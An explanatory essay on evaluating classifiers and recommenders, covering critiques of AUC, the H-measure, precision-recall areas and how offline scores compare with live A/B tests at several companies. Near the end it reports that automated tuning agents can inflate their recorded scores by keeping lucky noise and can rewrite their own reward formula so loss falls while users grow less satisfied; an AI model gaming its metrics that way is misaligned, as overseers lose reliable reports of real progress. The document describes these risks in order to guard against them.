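ROC curves probably cross often. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, points out that developers tend to improve a model in small steps and compare versions with similar curves, so one curve is unlikely to lie above the others throughout. He cites a 1998 comparison of several classifiers on ten data sets, in which one classifier had the highest curve throughout on only one data set. The sample is small and old, but the reasoning still applies to how people develop models.

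A model with a lower AUC can also do better in a medical setting. Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict breast cancer. Guidelines recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen to women above a certain risk, but the threshold is 1.66%, 2% or 3%, depending on the guideline. The model with the highest AUC (0.606) was a logistic regression that took breast density into account. Another model, adjusted during training for a 2% threshold, had an AUC of 0.591, but its average loss was about a fifth lower on a version of log loss restricted to thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. This loss depends on calibration as well as ranking, so crossing curves may explain only part of the gap.

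### Hand's objection

Statisticians already knew that ROC curves can cross when Hand raised the more basic objection that AUC evaluates each model using different misclassification costs. Comparing two AUCs is then like measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, and deciding who is taller by comparing the numbers.

His argument begins with a company that always chooses its best threshold. Let $c$ be its cost ratio and $\pi$ the prevalence. With the costs scaled as for the Brier score ($c$ for a false alarm, $1-c$ for a miss), the company's average cost per payment is

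$$c\,(1-\pi)\times\text{false positive rate}+(1-c)\,\pi\times(1-\text{sensitivity})$$

and it picks the threshold that makes this as small as possible.

If $c$ is unknown, we can average this lowest cost over many values of $c$, as the Brier score does, but give more weight to the plausible values. A calibrated model's best threshold is $c$, so weighting cost ratios is the same as weighting thresholds.

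Hand shows which weights lead to AUC. If we draw a payment at random, use its calibrated score as the cost ratio, and repeat this for all payments, the average lowest cost is

$$2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUC})$$

When two models face the same test data, $\pi$ is the same for both, so the one with the higher AUC has the lower average cost. This doesn't justify AUC, because the weights in each average come from the model's own scores and so differ between models. The payment example shows how far apart the two sets of weights can be.

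| Grade of suspicion | Weight for A | False alarms per miss for A | Weight for B | False alarms per miss for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.5% | 2.0 | 1.6% | 1.5 |
| Middle | 19.3% | 42 | 19.0% | 94 |
| Bottom | 79.2% | 1,584 | 79.4% | 528 |

Nearly four fifths of the weight in A's assessment is on the assumption that a miss is as bad as 1,584 false alarms, while the same share of B's is on 528. Averaging each model's lowest costs with its own weights gives 0.00158 for A and 0.00226 for B, exactly the values the formula gives from their AUCs. A real model with many different scores would have a smoother list, but the list would still be specific to that model. How bad a missed fraud is depends on the company's business, not on which model it uses.

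### The H-measure

Hand's remedy is to use the same weights for every model. His H-measure is

$$H=1-\frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

where $L$ is the average lowest cost under the chosen weights and $L_{\max}$ is the same average for a model whose scores carry no information. H is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for a useless model.

Ideally, users would choose weights that reflect their own costs. For users who don't, Hand proposed the Beta(2,2) distribution as a standard. Its density, $6c(1-c)$, is highest where the two mistakes cost the same and falls to zero at the extremes. He rejected equal weights because they treat extremely unequal costs as just as likely as moderate ones. He admitted that his choice was arbitrary, but said it would at least let researchers compare models on the same basis.

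Of two models tested on a small set of bank customers, the one with the higher AUC had the lower H. It used mortgage and spending data, and had an AUC of 0.591 and an H of 0.035. The other used age, number of children, other dependants and phone ownership, and had an AUC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038. Both models are so weak and so close that sampling error could account for the difference. The example shows that the two measures can rank models differently, but not how often they do.

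Users soon found that Beta(2,2) did not suit rare events, where a miss is usually much worse than a false alarm. Hand and Anagnostopoulos, who mention researchers working with prevalences of 2.4% and 0.032%, proposed Beta($1+\pi$, $2-\pi$) instead. This distribution peaks where the cost ratio equals the prevalence $\pi$, which is the ratio the Youden index assumes.

Both versions of H reverse AUC's ranking of the payment models. A scores 0.094 and B scores 0.164 with the original weights, and the scores are 0.225 and 0.326 with the revised weights. The company that texts would therefore buy the wrong model if it relied on either version. The revised distribution peaks at a cost ratio of 0.01, but it is so wide that its average is about one third. Less than 4% of its weight falls below 0.02, where both companies' cost ratios lie. Hand and Anagnostopoulos advise users with a rough idea of their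 cost ratio to place the peak at that value, and to make the distribution narrower the surer they are. If the company that texts centred a narrow enough distribution on its own cost ratio of 0.005, H would rank A first.

### A defence of AUC

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept Hand's algebra but question his assumption that users always find the best threshold. Users may know nothing about ROC curves, and the best threshold on test data may not be the best one later. Flach and colleagues therefore separate the threshold from the costs. They draw the cost ratio evenly from 0 to 1, then pick a case at random and use its score as the threshold. If the two costs add up to 2, the expected cost per case is

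$$2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUC})+\frac{\pi^2+(1-\pi)^2}{2}$$

On this reading, a higher AUC again means a lower expected cost, but the rule is now the same for every model, which makes AUC a consistent average.

But hardly any company would use a random payment's score as its threshold, since that flags about half of all payments on average. In the payment example, the expected cost is about 0.492 with either model, compared with 0.01 for flagging nothing. Flach and colleagues also derive a version in which the total cost of missing every positive equals, on average, the total cost of flagging every negative. In that version the expected cost is $(1-\text{AUC})/2+1/4$, which is 0.29 for model A, compared with 0.5 for flagging nothing, so the models are at least worth using. Even a perfect model would have an expected cost of 0.25, because the thresholds are badly chosen.

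Hand's objection holds if people adjust their thresholds to their costs. AUC measures their expected loss consistently if they ignore costs when setting thresholds. A company that has worked out what a false alarm costs is closer to the first case, although it will not choose the best threshold every time. Flach and colleagues also show that H is a variation on an older measure, the area under the cost curve, which plots a model's lowest cost against the operating conditions. They consider H's Beta weights no less arbitrary than equal weights.

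Both sides agree on what AUC means as a measure of ranking. Hand and Anagnostopoulos limit the objection to decisions that depend only on a case's own score and a threshold. It does not apply when the decision also depends on how other cases score, as with a waiting list.

### Ranking under a limited budget

The fraud team with time for only 150 calls uses whatever score the 150th customer has as its threshold. If nobody knows how many cases a team will be able to check, and every share from none to all is equally likely, then Hand gives the average sensitivity as

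$$\frac{\pi}{2}+(1-\pi)\,\text{AUC}$$

That is 91.6% for model A and 88.2% for model B. The formula uses no prices and treats both models alike. For a team in that position, the model with the higher AUC is better on average.

But few teams are that uncertain. If clerks choose at random among payments in the same grade, B finds more frauds than A for any budget up to about 1,300 of the 10,000 payments. With 150 calls, B finds about 59 and A about 50. AUC averages over all budgets, so it is of little use to a team that will never check more than a few percent of cases.

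Flores and colleagues sort the common metrics by whether the user can decide each case independently or has a fixed number of places, and by whether the threshold is known when the model is chosen.

| | Each case decided independently | Limited number of places |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or budget known | Net benefit (accuracy if both mistakes cost the same) | Precision or recall among the top K cases |
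| Threshold or budget uncertain | Brier score, log loss (over plausible cost ratios) | AUC, area under the precision-recall curve |

Net benefit is the number of true positives minus the false positives weighted by their relative cost, per case.

The company that sends texts belongs in the left column, because sending one more text does not prevent another. The team that can make 150 calls belongs at the top right. AUC suits a hospital filling a varying number of intensive care beds. Flores and colleagues believe that most real decisions belong at the bottom left. Their survey cannot confirm this, because it counted metrics in papers, not decisions in organisations. At CHIL, a conference on machine learning in health, 78.8% of the 2024 papers with binary classifiers used AUC, although many medical decisions, such as whether to offer a patient tamoxifen, do not take a place from anyone else.

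### Measuring only part of the curve

The partial AUC leaves out irrelevant thresholds by measuring the area under only part of the curve, but the choice of part matters a great deal. B has the larger area between false positive rates of 0% and 20%. It is the better model for the company that phones, but not for the company that texts, whose best threshold is at the very end of that range. Flores and colleagues object that it is unclear why anyone would want to limit the false positive rate rather than the costs.

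The area under the precision-recall curve is the other common alternative, and many researchers believe that it is better than AUC whenever positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this is wrong. They show that the two areas can be written in nearly the same form:

$$\text{AUC}=1-\mathbb{E}\left[\text{FPR}\right]\qquad \text{PR area}=1-(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{share of cases flagged}}\right]$$

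Both averages are taken over the positives, with each positive's score as the threshold, and FPR is the false positive rate at that threshold. The precision-recall version divides FPR by the share of cases flagged, which is small near the top of the list, so mistakes there count for more. If a new model swaps a fraud with the honest payment ranked just above it, AUC rises by 1/990,000 wherever the swap happens on the list. The precision-recall area rises more for a swap near the top than for one lower down.

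The choice between the two areas therefore depends on which part of the list matters to the user. In the payment example, the precision-recall area is about 0.27 for B and 0.19 for A (each grade's share of the frauds times the precision reached at that grade, summed over the grades). Fraud is equally rare for both companies, but B, which has the larger precision-recall area, is the better model for the company that phones, while A, which has the higher AUC, is better for the company that texts.

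McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC when the context is unknown or misses are costly, and the area under the precision-recall curve when false alarms are costly, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules for expensive tests. But AUC picks the wrong model for the company that phones, even though a missed fraud costs it 50 times as much as a false alarm. With 99 honest payments for every fraud, that ratio is still too low to justify a loose threshold.

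They also warn that the area under the precision-recall curve can favour groups in which positives are more common. They simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly changed a model's ranking to raise this area. The model improved for the first group, but in the more realistic of two procedures it got worse for the second. Choosing changes by AUC improved it for both. On four real data sets the effect was milder, and it grew with the difference in prevalence between the groups. Where the prevalences were similar, the results were mixed.

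The criticized belief, that the area under the precision-recall curve is more informative when positives are rare, is widespread. A search of more than 1.5 million papers, assisted by a language model, found 424 that stated it. Of these, 167 cited nothing, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The most frequently cited source argued only that the curve itself can be more informative when positives are rare, which is also Google's advice. The area averages over thresholds, so a user can't focus on the ones that matter, as they can with the curve.

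### Is AUC to blame for bad risk scores?

Courts, schools and lenders use risk scores to make decisions about people, and the developers of these scores often report AUC as evidence that they work. In *The Misuse of AUC* (2023), Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues criticized this practice, saying that it "may hide policy choices under the guise of technical development". Baker, Bosch and colleagues, who quote this line in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024), agree that many of the problems the paper raises are serious but deny that AUC causes them.

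Much of Baker and colleagues' reply is convincing. They say the 2023 paper treats disagreement between AUC and accuracy as evidence against AUC. Accuracy is a poor standard for judging AUC, since both payment companies would maximize accuracy by flagging nothing. The critics also object that AUC ignores calibration and can hide differences between groups, but Baker and colleagues answer that accuracy has the same faults.

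Baker and colleagues are less convincing on statistical uncertainty. Both sides agree that AUC estimates become less certain when one class is rare, and Baker and colleagues say that other metrics suffer more. They also say that accuracy has no closed-form confidence interval, but accuracy on independent test cases is a proportion, and textbooks give several formulas for a proportion's confidence interval.

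Baker and colleagues concede that a user with one threshold in mind should measure performance at that threshold, but they see reasons to consider nearby thresholds too. Conditions change after deployment, many scores only inform a human's decision, and an organisation may have several interventions with different costs. They recommend partial AUC for these cases and say that AUC is useful but should not be the only metric. Their three reasons justify averaging over a range of thresholds, but not over all of them. Hand's objection to AUC does not apply to accuracy.

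Both sides reject the idea that a particular AUC makes a model good enough to use. Baker and colleagues doubt that such thresholds are commonly used, but *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a study of risk tools in criminal justice, cites a 2017 definition that calls an AUC of 0.70 or higher "adequate" for these tools. The study adds that AUC is appropriate only when the aim is to rank people correctly.

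A judge who is considering detention needs to know how often a "high risk" label is right. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) estimates this for tools with an AUC of about 0.70. If half of the people assessed go on to commit the offence, about 70% of the labels are correct. This falls to about 25% if 10% do, and to about 10% if 3% do. A German study of reoffending tools, *Qualitätsmaße binärer Klassifikationen im Bereich kriminalprognostischer Instrumente der vierten Generation* (2018), found that AUC can differ unacceptably from precision among the highest-ranked people, a measure it considers closer to the judge's decision. It adds that specialists warn against relying on precision alone.

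AUC does not depend on prevalence, so researchers can compare it between places where an event is common and places where it is rare. But a company cannot tell from AUC when a change in prevalence makes another model the better choice. Suppose fraud became ten times rarer, with 10 frauds in 10,000 payments, while both ROC curves stayed the same. For the company that texts, A loose would now cost about 10,490 euros, more than the 10,000 euros lost by flagging nothing. B strict would cost about 4,000 euros. The company should switch from A to B, although A's AUC would still be 0.920 and B's 0.886.

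## Do better offline scores lead to better results in live tests?

The choice between models A and B has so far rested on stored payments and assumed prices. The company could also run both models on real payments for a few weeks and compare its losses under each. Large websites often run trials like this, and several have published how the results compared with the models' offline scores. Nearly all the evidence concerns recommender systems, which choose the products, articles or posts that each user sees, because a website can easily show different things to different people. The relationship between offline scores and live results may be different for fraud detectors and medical models.

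### How a live test works

A live test, or A/B test, randomly assigns each user to the current system or the new one and runs both over the same weeks. Because the assignment is random, a difference in sales or losses that is too large to be luck must come from the new system. The test measures value directly by comparing the new system with what the company does now.

Companies can't test everything this way. Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, who worked at the advertising company Criteo, explain that a test usually takes several weeks and that engineers must first bring the prototype up to production standard. Tests take long partly because the effects are small. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between two rates close to $p$ requires about

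$$n=\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

observations in each group. In display advertising about one recommendation in 1,000 gets a click, and Criteo usually looks for improvements of about 1%. With $p=0.001$ and $\delta=0.00001$, each group needs about 160 million recommendations.

Engineers can shorten a test by counting only the users for whom the two models give different answers. Motohashi (2019), in a talk on machine learning at the travel website Booking.com, gives the example of a model that is right 80% of the time. A new model corrects half of its errors but gets another 5% of cases wrong, so the two differ on only 15% of cases. If the test also counted the other 85%, where the models agree, it would need nearly seven times as many users to detect the same improvement.

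The two groups must also not affect each other. If the payment company ran models A and B side by side with the same clerks, the many alarms from one model would delay calls to customers in both groups.

Live tests are slow, so companies screen candidate models offline and test only the most promising ones live. How much they lose depends on how well the offline scores agree with the live results.

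### Do offline gains carry over?

Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez (2019), in *150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, compared offline scores with live test results at Booking.com. In each test, a new model competed with one that had already proved its worth in an earlier test. They compared the difference in the two models' offline scores with the change in a business metric, such as the share of visitors who book. The offline score was AUC for classifiers and mean reciprocal rank for models that order a list. (Mean reciprocal rank is the average of one divided by the position of the right answer, so it is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.) The correlation was about −0.1, and they call offline performance "just a health check".

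The plot covers only 46 models, or 23 comparisons, which is too few to show that offline scores are useless. By the usual approximation, the 90% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.1 runs from about −0.44 to 0.26, so a modest positive relationship is still possible. The points also mix AUC with mean reciprocal rank, and a 1% gain in one may not be worth the same as a 1% gain in the other.

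Measurement noise also pulls a correlation towards zero. If the true correlation is 0.6, but luck accounts for half of the variance in measured business gains and a fifth of the variance in offline gains, the measured correlation would be about 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or 0.38. Successive versions of a mature model tend to perform similarly, so the noise is large relative to the real differences between them.

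The choice of which models to test probably matters too. The older model in each pair had already succeeded with real users, and a team would be unlikely to spend weeks testing a new one that looked hopeless offline. Similarly, height may be a poor predictor of who scores most among professional basketball players, though it has a lot to do with who becomes one. The plot therefore covers only models good enough to test, and among those, Booking.com found no sign that a somewhat better offline score brings more business.

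*ZoRRO* (Kruse, Tofteskov and colleagues, 2026) compares offline and live results for article recommenders on the website of the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet. The researchers' own system, also called ZoRRO, needs no training. It favours recent articles that resemble what the reader has read before, and has only two adjustable settings. Its main rival, NRMS, is a neural network with about 323,000 parameters. The offline test drew on an archive of over 37 million records of what readers were shown and clicked. In November 2024 the team ran a six-day live test in which 45% of users got ZoRRO, 45% got NRMS and 10% got a list of the most popular articles.

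| | ZoRRO | NRMS | Most popular articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC offline (out of 100) | **63.80** | 62.46 | 59.70 |
| Click rate in the live test | 4.19% | **4.33%** | 2.96% |

ZoRRO had a higher AUC than NRMS offline but a lower click rate in the live test. The gap in click rate is about 3.4 standard errors, based on the variances that Kruse and colleagues report, so it is unlikely to be due to luck. The gap is small, though, as NRMS got only about 3% more clicks than ZoRRO. The popularity list came last by a wide margin in both tests, so AUC correctly identified the weakest system but put the two better ones in the wrong order.

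Kruse and colleagues suggest some reasons for the reversal. The archive mostly records the front page, where fresh news matters most, while the live recommendations appeared further down the page. ZoRRO's emphasis on recent articles probably helped it more in the archive than in the live slot. On average, the newest and oldest articles in ZoRRO's top five were less than ten hours apart, compared with almost 21 hours for NRMS.

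ZoRRO's offline lead was not entirely consistent either. Kruse and colleagues tried four ways of representing the articles' text as numbers in both systems. ZoRRO had the higher AUC with three of them and NRMS with the fourth.

The newspaper might still prefer ZoRRO, which answers a request in half a millisecond, while NRMS takes 341. The choice of system also affects what people read. News made up 47% of ZoRRO's live recommendations and 21% of NRMS's, and NRMS recommended much more sport. An editor may care more about this mix of topics than about 3% of clicks, and neither AUC nor the click rate measures it.

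LinkedIn's engineers compared offline and live results for several changes to its main feed. Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, describe four of them:

| Change | Offline | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking posts with a language model | Promising in early experiments | Never beat the existing system |
| Feeding some data into the model at an earlier stage | AUC up 0.04% | No difference on the main metrics |
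| Adding a module that reads each member's history | Better | Better, but slower to run |
| New ranking model built around that history | Better as the model grew | Time spent up 2.10%; likes, comments and reshares up 3.52% |

The language model did well on posts from strangers but badly on posts from a member's own network, because engineers found it hard to describe the strength of a relationship in text. The last model now serves most of the feed's traffic. It increased time spent by 2.38% for daily users and 0.82% for monthly users, but had no measurable effect for new members. A company that wants to win over newcomers would not see this difference in an overall offline score.

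Airbnb's experience was also mixed. *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (Haldar et al., 2018) reports that the team replaced its older search system with neural networks after repeated experiments on the old system left bookings unchanged. The first neural network made no difference to bookings either, but over the following models bookings rose along with the offline score, nDCG, which is higher when wanted items are nearer the top of the list.

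A large offline gain can lead to a smaller gain in a live test. LinkedIn recommends people by using one model to retrieve a pool of candidates and another to rank them. *PAIR* (2026) describes a new retrieval model that greatly improved the offline retrieval score. It also improved results in a live test, but by less, because the ranking model and product rules still determined which candidates a member saw.

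Simulated users let researchers test many recommenders under identical conditions, which companies don't have time to do live. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) ran eleven recommenders in six simulated worlds, most with 1,000 users and 1,700 items. In one world, users grow fonder of the topics they are shown but get bored if they see the same one too often in a short time. The researchers scored each recommender offline on a random sample of ratings, then let it recommend items, learn from the responses and recommend again. They measured live performance as the average rating users gave to the recommended items.

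In simulations by Krauth and colleagues, recommenders' offline scores correlated with their live performance across a range of environments. Beyond a certain point, though, gains in nDCG brought only slight gains in ratings, and the ranking of the recommenders depended on how much data they started with. The researchers consider offline metrics useful when a live test is impossible but doubt that small improvements are worth pursuing.

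The simulation favours offline metrics because it uses randomly sampled ratings, whereas a real company's data come from what its previous system showed users. If the benefit of better offline scores shrinks among the top-scoring models even in the simulation, it probably shrinks at least as much on a real website.

### Which offline metric goes with which result?

The newspaper's live test measured clicks, but a shop depends on sales. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) looked at both clicks and sales on the website of OTTO, a large German online retailer.

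A company would normally have to build and run many models at once to find out how an offline metric relates to sales. Wilm and Normann instead trained a single model to predict which product a user will click next and whether the user will then order it. One of the model's inputs sets the relative importance of these two tasks. For two weeks in 2024, they randomly split OTTO's users into five groups and used a different setting for each. Each group received about 5.3 million recommendations.

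They scored every setting offline with two metrics. Recall@20 is the share of test clicks where the clicked product was in the model's top 20. Order density is the share of those correctly predicted clicks that led to an order. Multiplying the two gives the share of all test clicks that the model predicted and that led to an order, which should be close to what a shop wants.

| When this offline metric rose by 1% | this business metric changed by | 95% interval |
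|---|---|---|
| Recall@20 | Clicks per recommendation: +0.90% | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Order density | Orders per click: +1.26% | 0.33 to 2.19 |
| Product of the two | Units sold: +0.76% | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| Recall@20 | Orders per click: −0.20% | −0.37 to −0.04 |

Settings that favoured clicks made each click slightly less likely to end in a purchase, but OTTO still sold more with them. A 0.9% rise in clicks with a 0.2% fall in orders per click gives about 0.7% more orders. Choosing a setting by orders per click alone would therefore have led to fewer sales.

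These relationships are much tighter than any found at Booking.com, partly because the test used large groups and compared five settings of one model that differed in only one respect. The result doesn't show that a quite different model with a higher Recall@20 would also get more clicks. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis treats every recommendation as a separate observation although the same user sees many.

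A company can also use the method with a model that has only one goal. Wilm and Normann suggest adding an artificial second goal that pushes the model towards giving every product the same probability. The company could then worsen its model by known amounts and measure the effect on sales to learn how much a point on its offline metric is worth. It would lose some sales during the experiment.

### How the offline test is built

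Two teams can use the same metric and still get different offline results, because each test involves many choices about data. LinkedIn's training data include only a tenth of the posts that members saw but did not click, which saves computing time. Hertel and colleagues warn against doing the same in the test data, because it inflates AUC and weakens its agreement with live results.

This is a little surprising, because AUC does not depend on prevalence, so dropping negatives at random should leave it about the same. But LinkedIn's sampling depends on clicks, while the model also predicts other actions, such as lingering over a post. The discarded posts are therefore not a random sample of the negatives for those actions.

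Even random sampling distorts metrics that count only the top of a list. Suppose a shop has 10,000 products and each user wants one of them. Model C ranks the right product first for 10% of users and 500th for everyone else, while model D ranks it 150th for everyone. If the shop shows 20 products, C finds the right one for 10% of users and D never does. Suppose a researcher then saves time by testing each model on the right product and a random tenth of the others. A product in 150th place has only about 15 others above it in the reduced list, so D puts it in the top 20 for about 90% of users, while C still does so for 10%. D therefore scores higher on the reduced test, and also on AUC (0.985 against 0.955), although C is the better model for this shop.

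*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) concludes that the differences commonly reported between models may owe as much to the evaluation protocol as to the models. Most offline data sets are sparse, meaning that each user has interacted with only a few items and nobody knows what they think of the rest. The paper compares evaluations on sparse data with evaluations on denser data and finds that their agreement depends strongly on the data set and on details such as how researchers filter the data and split them into training and test sets.

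Sometimes the offline test is sound, but bugs in the live system change the model's scores. LinkedIn's team rescored logged sessions offline and compared the results with the scores the live system had produced for them. The scores should have matched. Where they didn't, the team found numerous bugs in the live system, many of them caused by data reaching the model in a different form than in the offline test. Fixing them narrowed the gap between offline and live results. If a model does well offline but disappoints live, it makes sense to check for such bugs before blaming the metric.

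### Estimating a live result from logged data

A company can use its records to estimate a new system's clicks or sales directly, rather than look for an offline metric that correlates with them. But the records show how users responded to the old system's choices, not the new one's. If the old system chooses partly at random and the company records the probability of each choice, the company can correct for this by reweighting the records.

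Suppose a shop's current system shows a visitor product P with probability 90% and product Q with probability 10%. In 1,000 visits it shows P 900 times and gets 9 clicks, and shows Q 100 times and gets 3 clicks, for an overall click rate of 1.2%. A new system would show P 40% of the time and Q 60%. Each click on P then counts for 40/90 of a click, because the new system would show P less often, and each click on Q counts for 60/10, or 6. The estimated click rate of the new system is

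$$\frac{9\times\frac{40}{90}+3\times 6}{1000}=\frac{4+18}{1000}=2.2\%$$

The 2.2% estimate is right if the click rates in the sample are typical, since 40% of 1% plus 60% of 3% is also 2.2%. The shop gets this figure without showing the new system to anybody.

Because each click on Q has a weight of 6, a few clicks can change the estimate a lot. With one click on Q instead of three, the estimate would be 1.0%, and with five it would be 3.4%. This problem is far worse for real recommenders, because they choose a whole ordered list. There are about 858 billion ways to pick and order 6 products out of 100, so the new system may often choose a list that the old one almost never showed. A single click on such a list can get an enormous weight.

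The usual remedy is to cap the weights. With a cap of 2, the shop's estimate is (4 + 3 × 2)/1,000, or 1.0%. This is lower than the current system's 1.2%, so the shop would reject a system that would have nearly doubled its clicks. A cap lowers the weights of choices that the new system makes more often than the current one, and if the new system is good, these are its best choices. Gilotte and colleagues looked for a cap that would limit both noise and bias in data from a Criteo test. To measure a 1% improvement, they needed a cap below 100 to keep the noise low enough and above 10²³ to be sure of keeping the bias low enough.

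The shop can correct much of this error by dividing by the sum of the capped weights instead of the number of visits. The weights add up to 900 × 40/90 + 100 × 2 = 600, so the estimate is 10/600, or 1.7%, which correctly puts the new system ahead. This assumes that the missing part of the new system's results would look like the part that remains.

That assumption can fail when customers differ. In an example from Gilotte and colleagues, a tenth of customers are registered and bring in 10 each, while the rest bring in 1. A new system raises the registered customers' figure to 12 and changes nothing for the others, so the average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. But the cap removes 30% of the weight for registered customers, because they are the ones who see something new. The corrected estimate is

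$$\frac{0.1\times 0.7\times 12+0.9\times 1}{0.1\times 0.7+0.9}=1.8$$

and the new system again looks worse than the old. Gilotte and colleagues' solution is to make the correction separately within groups of similar cases, or even for each individual recommendation.

They then used all four methods to estimate the change in clicks in 39 past live tests, which covered a few hundred billion recommendations, and compared the estimates with the actual changes.

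| Method | Correlation with live result | Real improvements missed | Predicted improvements that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped weights | −0.15 (±0.35) | 64% | 28% |
| Corrected overall | 0.24 (±0.18) | 33% | 47% |
| Corrected within groups | 0.36 (±0.22) | 28% | 53% |
| Corrected for each recommendation | 0.49 (±0.13) | 16% | 56% |

The first and last rows use the same records, so a poor correlation between offline and live results may come from the way people compute the offline figure. Even the best method cannot replace live tests. Its correlation of 0.49 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in live results, and nearly half of the improvements it predicted did not appear in live tests. Gilotte and colleagues worry more about missed improvements, because a false prediction wastes a few weeks of testing, whereas a company that wrongly discards a good system may never find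 out. They therefore much prefer a screening method that misses 16% of improvements and leads to some wasted tests over one that misses 64%.

Offline estimates agreed much better with live tests at Netflix, on a simpler problem. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) estimates how much viewing is added by each row of titles that Netflix staff arrange on the homepage. It reweights logged data and divides by the sum of the weights. To check the estimates, Netflix removed rows in live tests and measured how much viewing it lost. Over 11 tests, the estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the results, a correlation of about 0.9.

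With only eleven tests, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.98 by the usual approximation. The team also tried several estimators before settling on one, and if it chose using these same tests, the correlation is somewhat inflated. The question was also easier than Criteo's, since removing whole rows probably has a larger and more predictable effect than reshuffling lists of products. Still, the estimate is clearly good enough to be useful to curators who otherwise have no measurement.

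Both companies' methods require the old system to have made some random choices. If it always showed the same product to the same kind of visitor, the records contain nothing about how those visitors would respond to other products, and weighting can't make up for that. The estimates are also only as useful as the outcome they predict. Criteo estimated clicks, and at OTTO more clicks went with fewer orders per click.

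### AI agents that tune against offline scores

Offline scores matter more when AI agents do the tuning. A team of engineers might try a few dozen changes to a recommender in a few months, while a system built on language models can try hundreds. Live tests don't get faster, because their speed depends on the number of users, so teams have to use offline scores to reject a much larger share of the ideas.

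*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes such a system at the Chinese company NetEase, which uses it to improve recommendations in DASHEN, an app for gaming communities. Language models with different specialities propose changes, criticise each other's proposals and write the code. Conventional software then trains the changed model, scores it offline and decides whether to keep the change. The language models cost only 3 to 4 yuan per attempt, excluding the computing cost of training. Engineers choose which of the changed models go to a live test.

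Several months of logs from two parts of the app contain 1,586 completed offline evaluations, and nine launch reviews from the same two parts recorded gains in live tests. In eight, users spent between 1.0% and 1.7% more time on the app's content, and in the ninth, a larger share of users viewed any content. Automated search against an offline score can evidently find changes that work on real users, but how often it does so is unknown. The records do not include how many candidates failed their live tests, and they do not reliably link a candidate's offline gain to its live gain, so Zhang and colleagues could not calculate a correlation like Booking.com's.

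Zhang and colleagues found a weakness in the offline part. If a change raises the offline score by more than a threshold in a single training run, the system keeps it, and the changed version becomes the baseline for all later experiments. But training the same model twice gives slightly different scores, so some changes pass by luck. Since the system keeps only increases, its recorded score climbs whether or not the models are getting better. They call this the "KEEP ratchet".

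They could not measure how much of the progress was luck, because the system's noise check was switched off, but the figures give some reason for concern. They use 0.001 as a reference threshold. The middle half of all the score changes spanned about 0.0012, so the threshold was no larger than the ordinary difference between attempts. If the measured differences for changes with no real effect had a standard deviation of 0.0005, about 2.3% of those changes would pass the threshold. That would be 36 in 1,586 attempts, about half the roughly 70 changes the system kept.

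As long as people decide what goes live, the harm from false progress is mostly wasted attempts and live tests. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a run before its result can change the baseline. Until then, the system can set a promising change aside without building on it.

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system for YouTube in which two agents use both offline scores and live results. The offline agent runs every five minutes to propose changes, start training runs and score the results. The online agent runs once a day to rank the candidates and decide which to test live and which running tests to stop. Both read a shared journal of every earlier attempt, with its offline score and any live result, so the offline agent can avoid kinds of change that scored well offline but then failed with users.

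Some of the agents' changes would make a simple offline score meaningless. YouTube trains its model to maximise a reward, a formula that combines signals such as watching and sharing to approximate user satisfaction. Changes to the model's structure do not affect the formula, so the agent can compare versions by their loss, which measures prediction error, and choose the one with the lowest. But the agent may also rewrite the formula. The loss then measures error against a different target, and a version can have a lower loss because its new target is easier to predict. For these changes the agent uses separate metrics that do not depend on the loss. Wang and colleagues warn that a model can improve its loss on a badly defined reward while making users less satisfied. They report several launches at YouTube, each after a live test.

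## Why can a more accurate model leave the outcome unchanged?

Booking.com found no link between better offline scores and better business results, and LinkedIn raised the AUC of its feed model slightly without any difference on its main metrics. The value of replacing one model with another has three parts:

$$\text{value}=\text{decisions changed}\times\text{average benefit per changed decision}-\text{extra running cost}$$

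Accuracy, F1 and AUC leave out the running cost and say little about what a changed decision is worth.

Suppose both payment companies switch from B strict to A loose, and A loose flags every payment that B strict flagged. Each company then changes 1,911 decisions, catching 30 more frauds and bothering 1,881 more honest customers. The company that texts gains 20,595 euros, or about 10.80 euros per changed decision, while the company that phones loses 7,620 euros, or about 4 euros per changed decision.

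### Few decisions change

Two yes-or-no models can disagree only where one of them is wrong. If the old model is right in 98% of cases and the new one in 98.5%, switching to the new one would change the answer in at most 3.5% of cases, and users would notice no difference in the rest.

In Motohashi's example, a new model raises accuracy from 80% to 85% and disagrees with the old model on 15% of cases. Suppose each model suggests a destination to 1,000 visitors, and 3% of visitors book after a good suggestion, compared with 2% after a bad one.

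| | Good suggestions | Bad suggestions | Bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 800 | 200 | 28.0 |
| New model | 850 | 150 | 28.5 |
| Perfect model | 1,000 | 0 | 30.0 |

The new model makes a quarter fewer errors but brings only 1.8% more bookings. It changes the suggestion for 150 visitors, but 50 of these changes are mistakes, which cancel out half of the 100 improvements.

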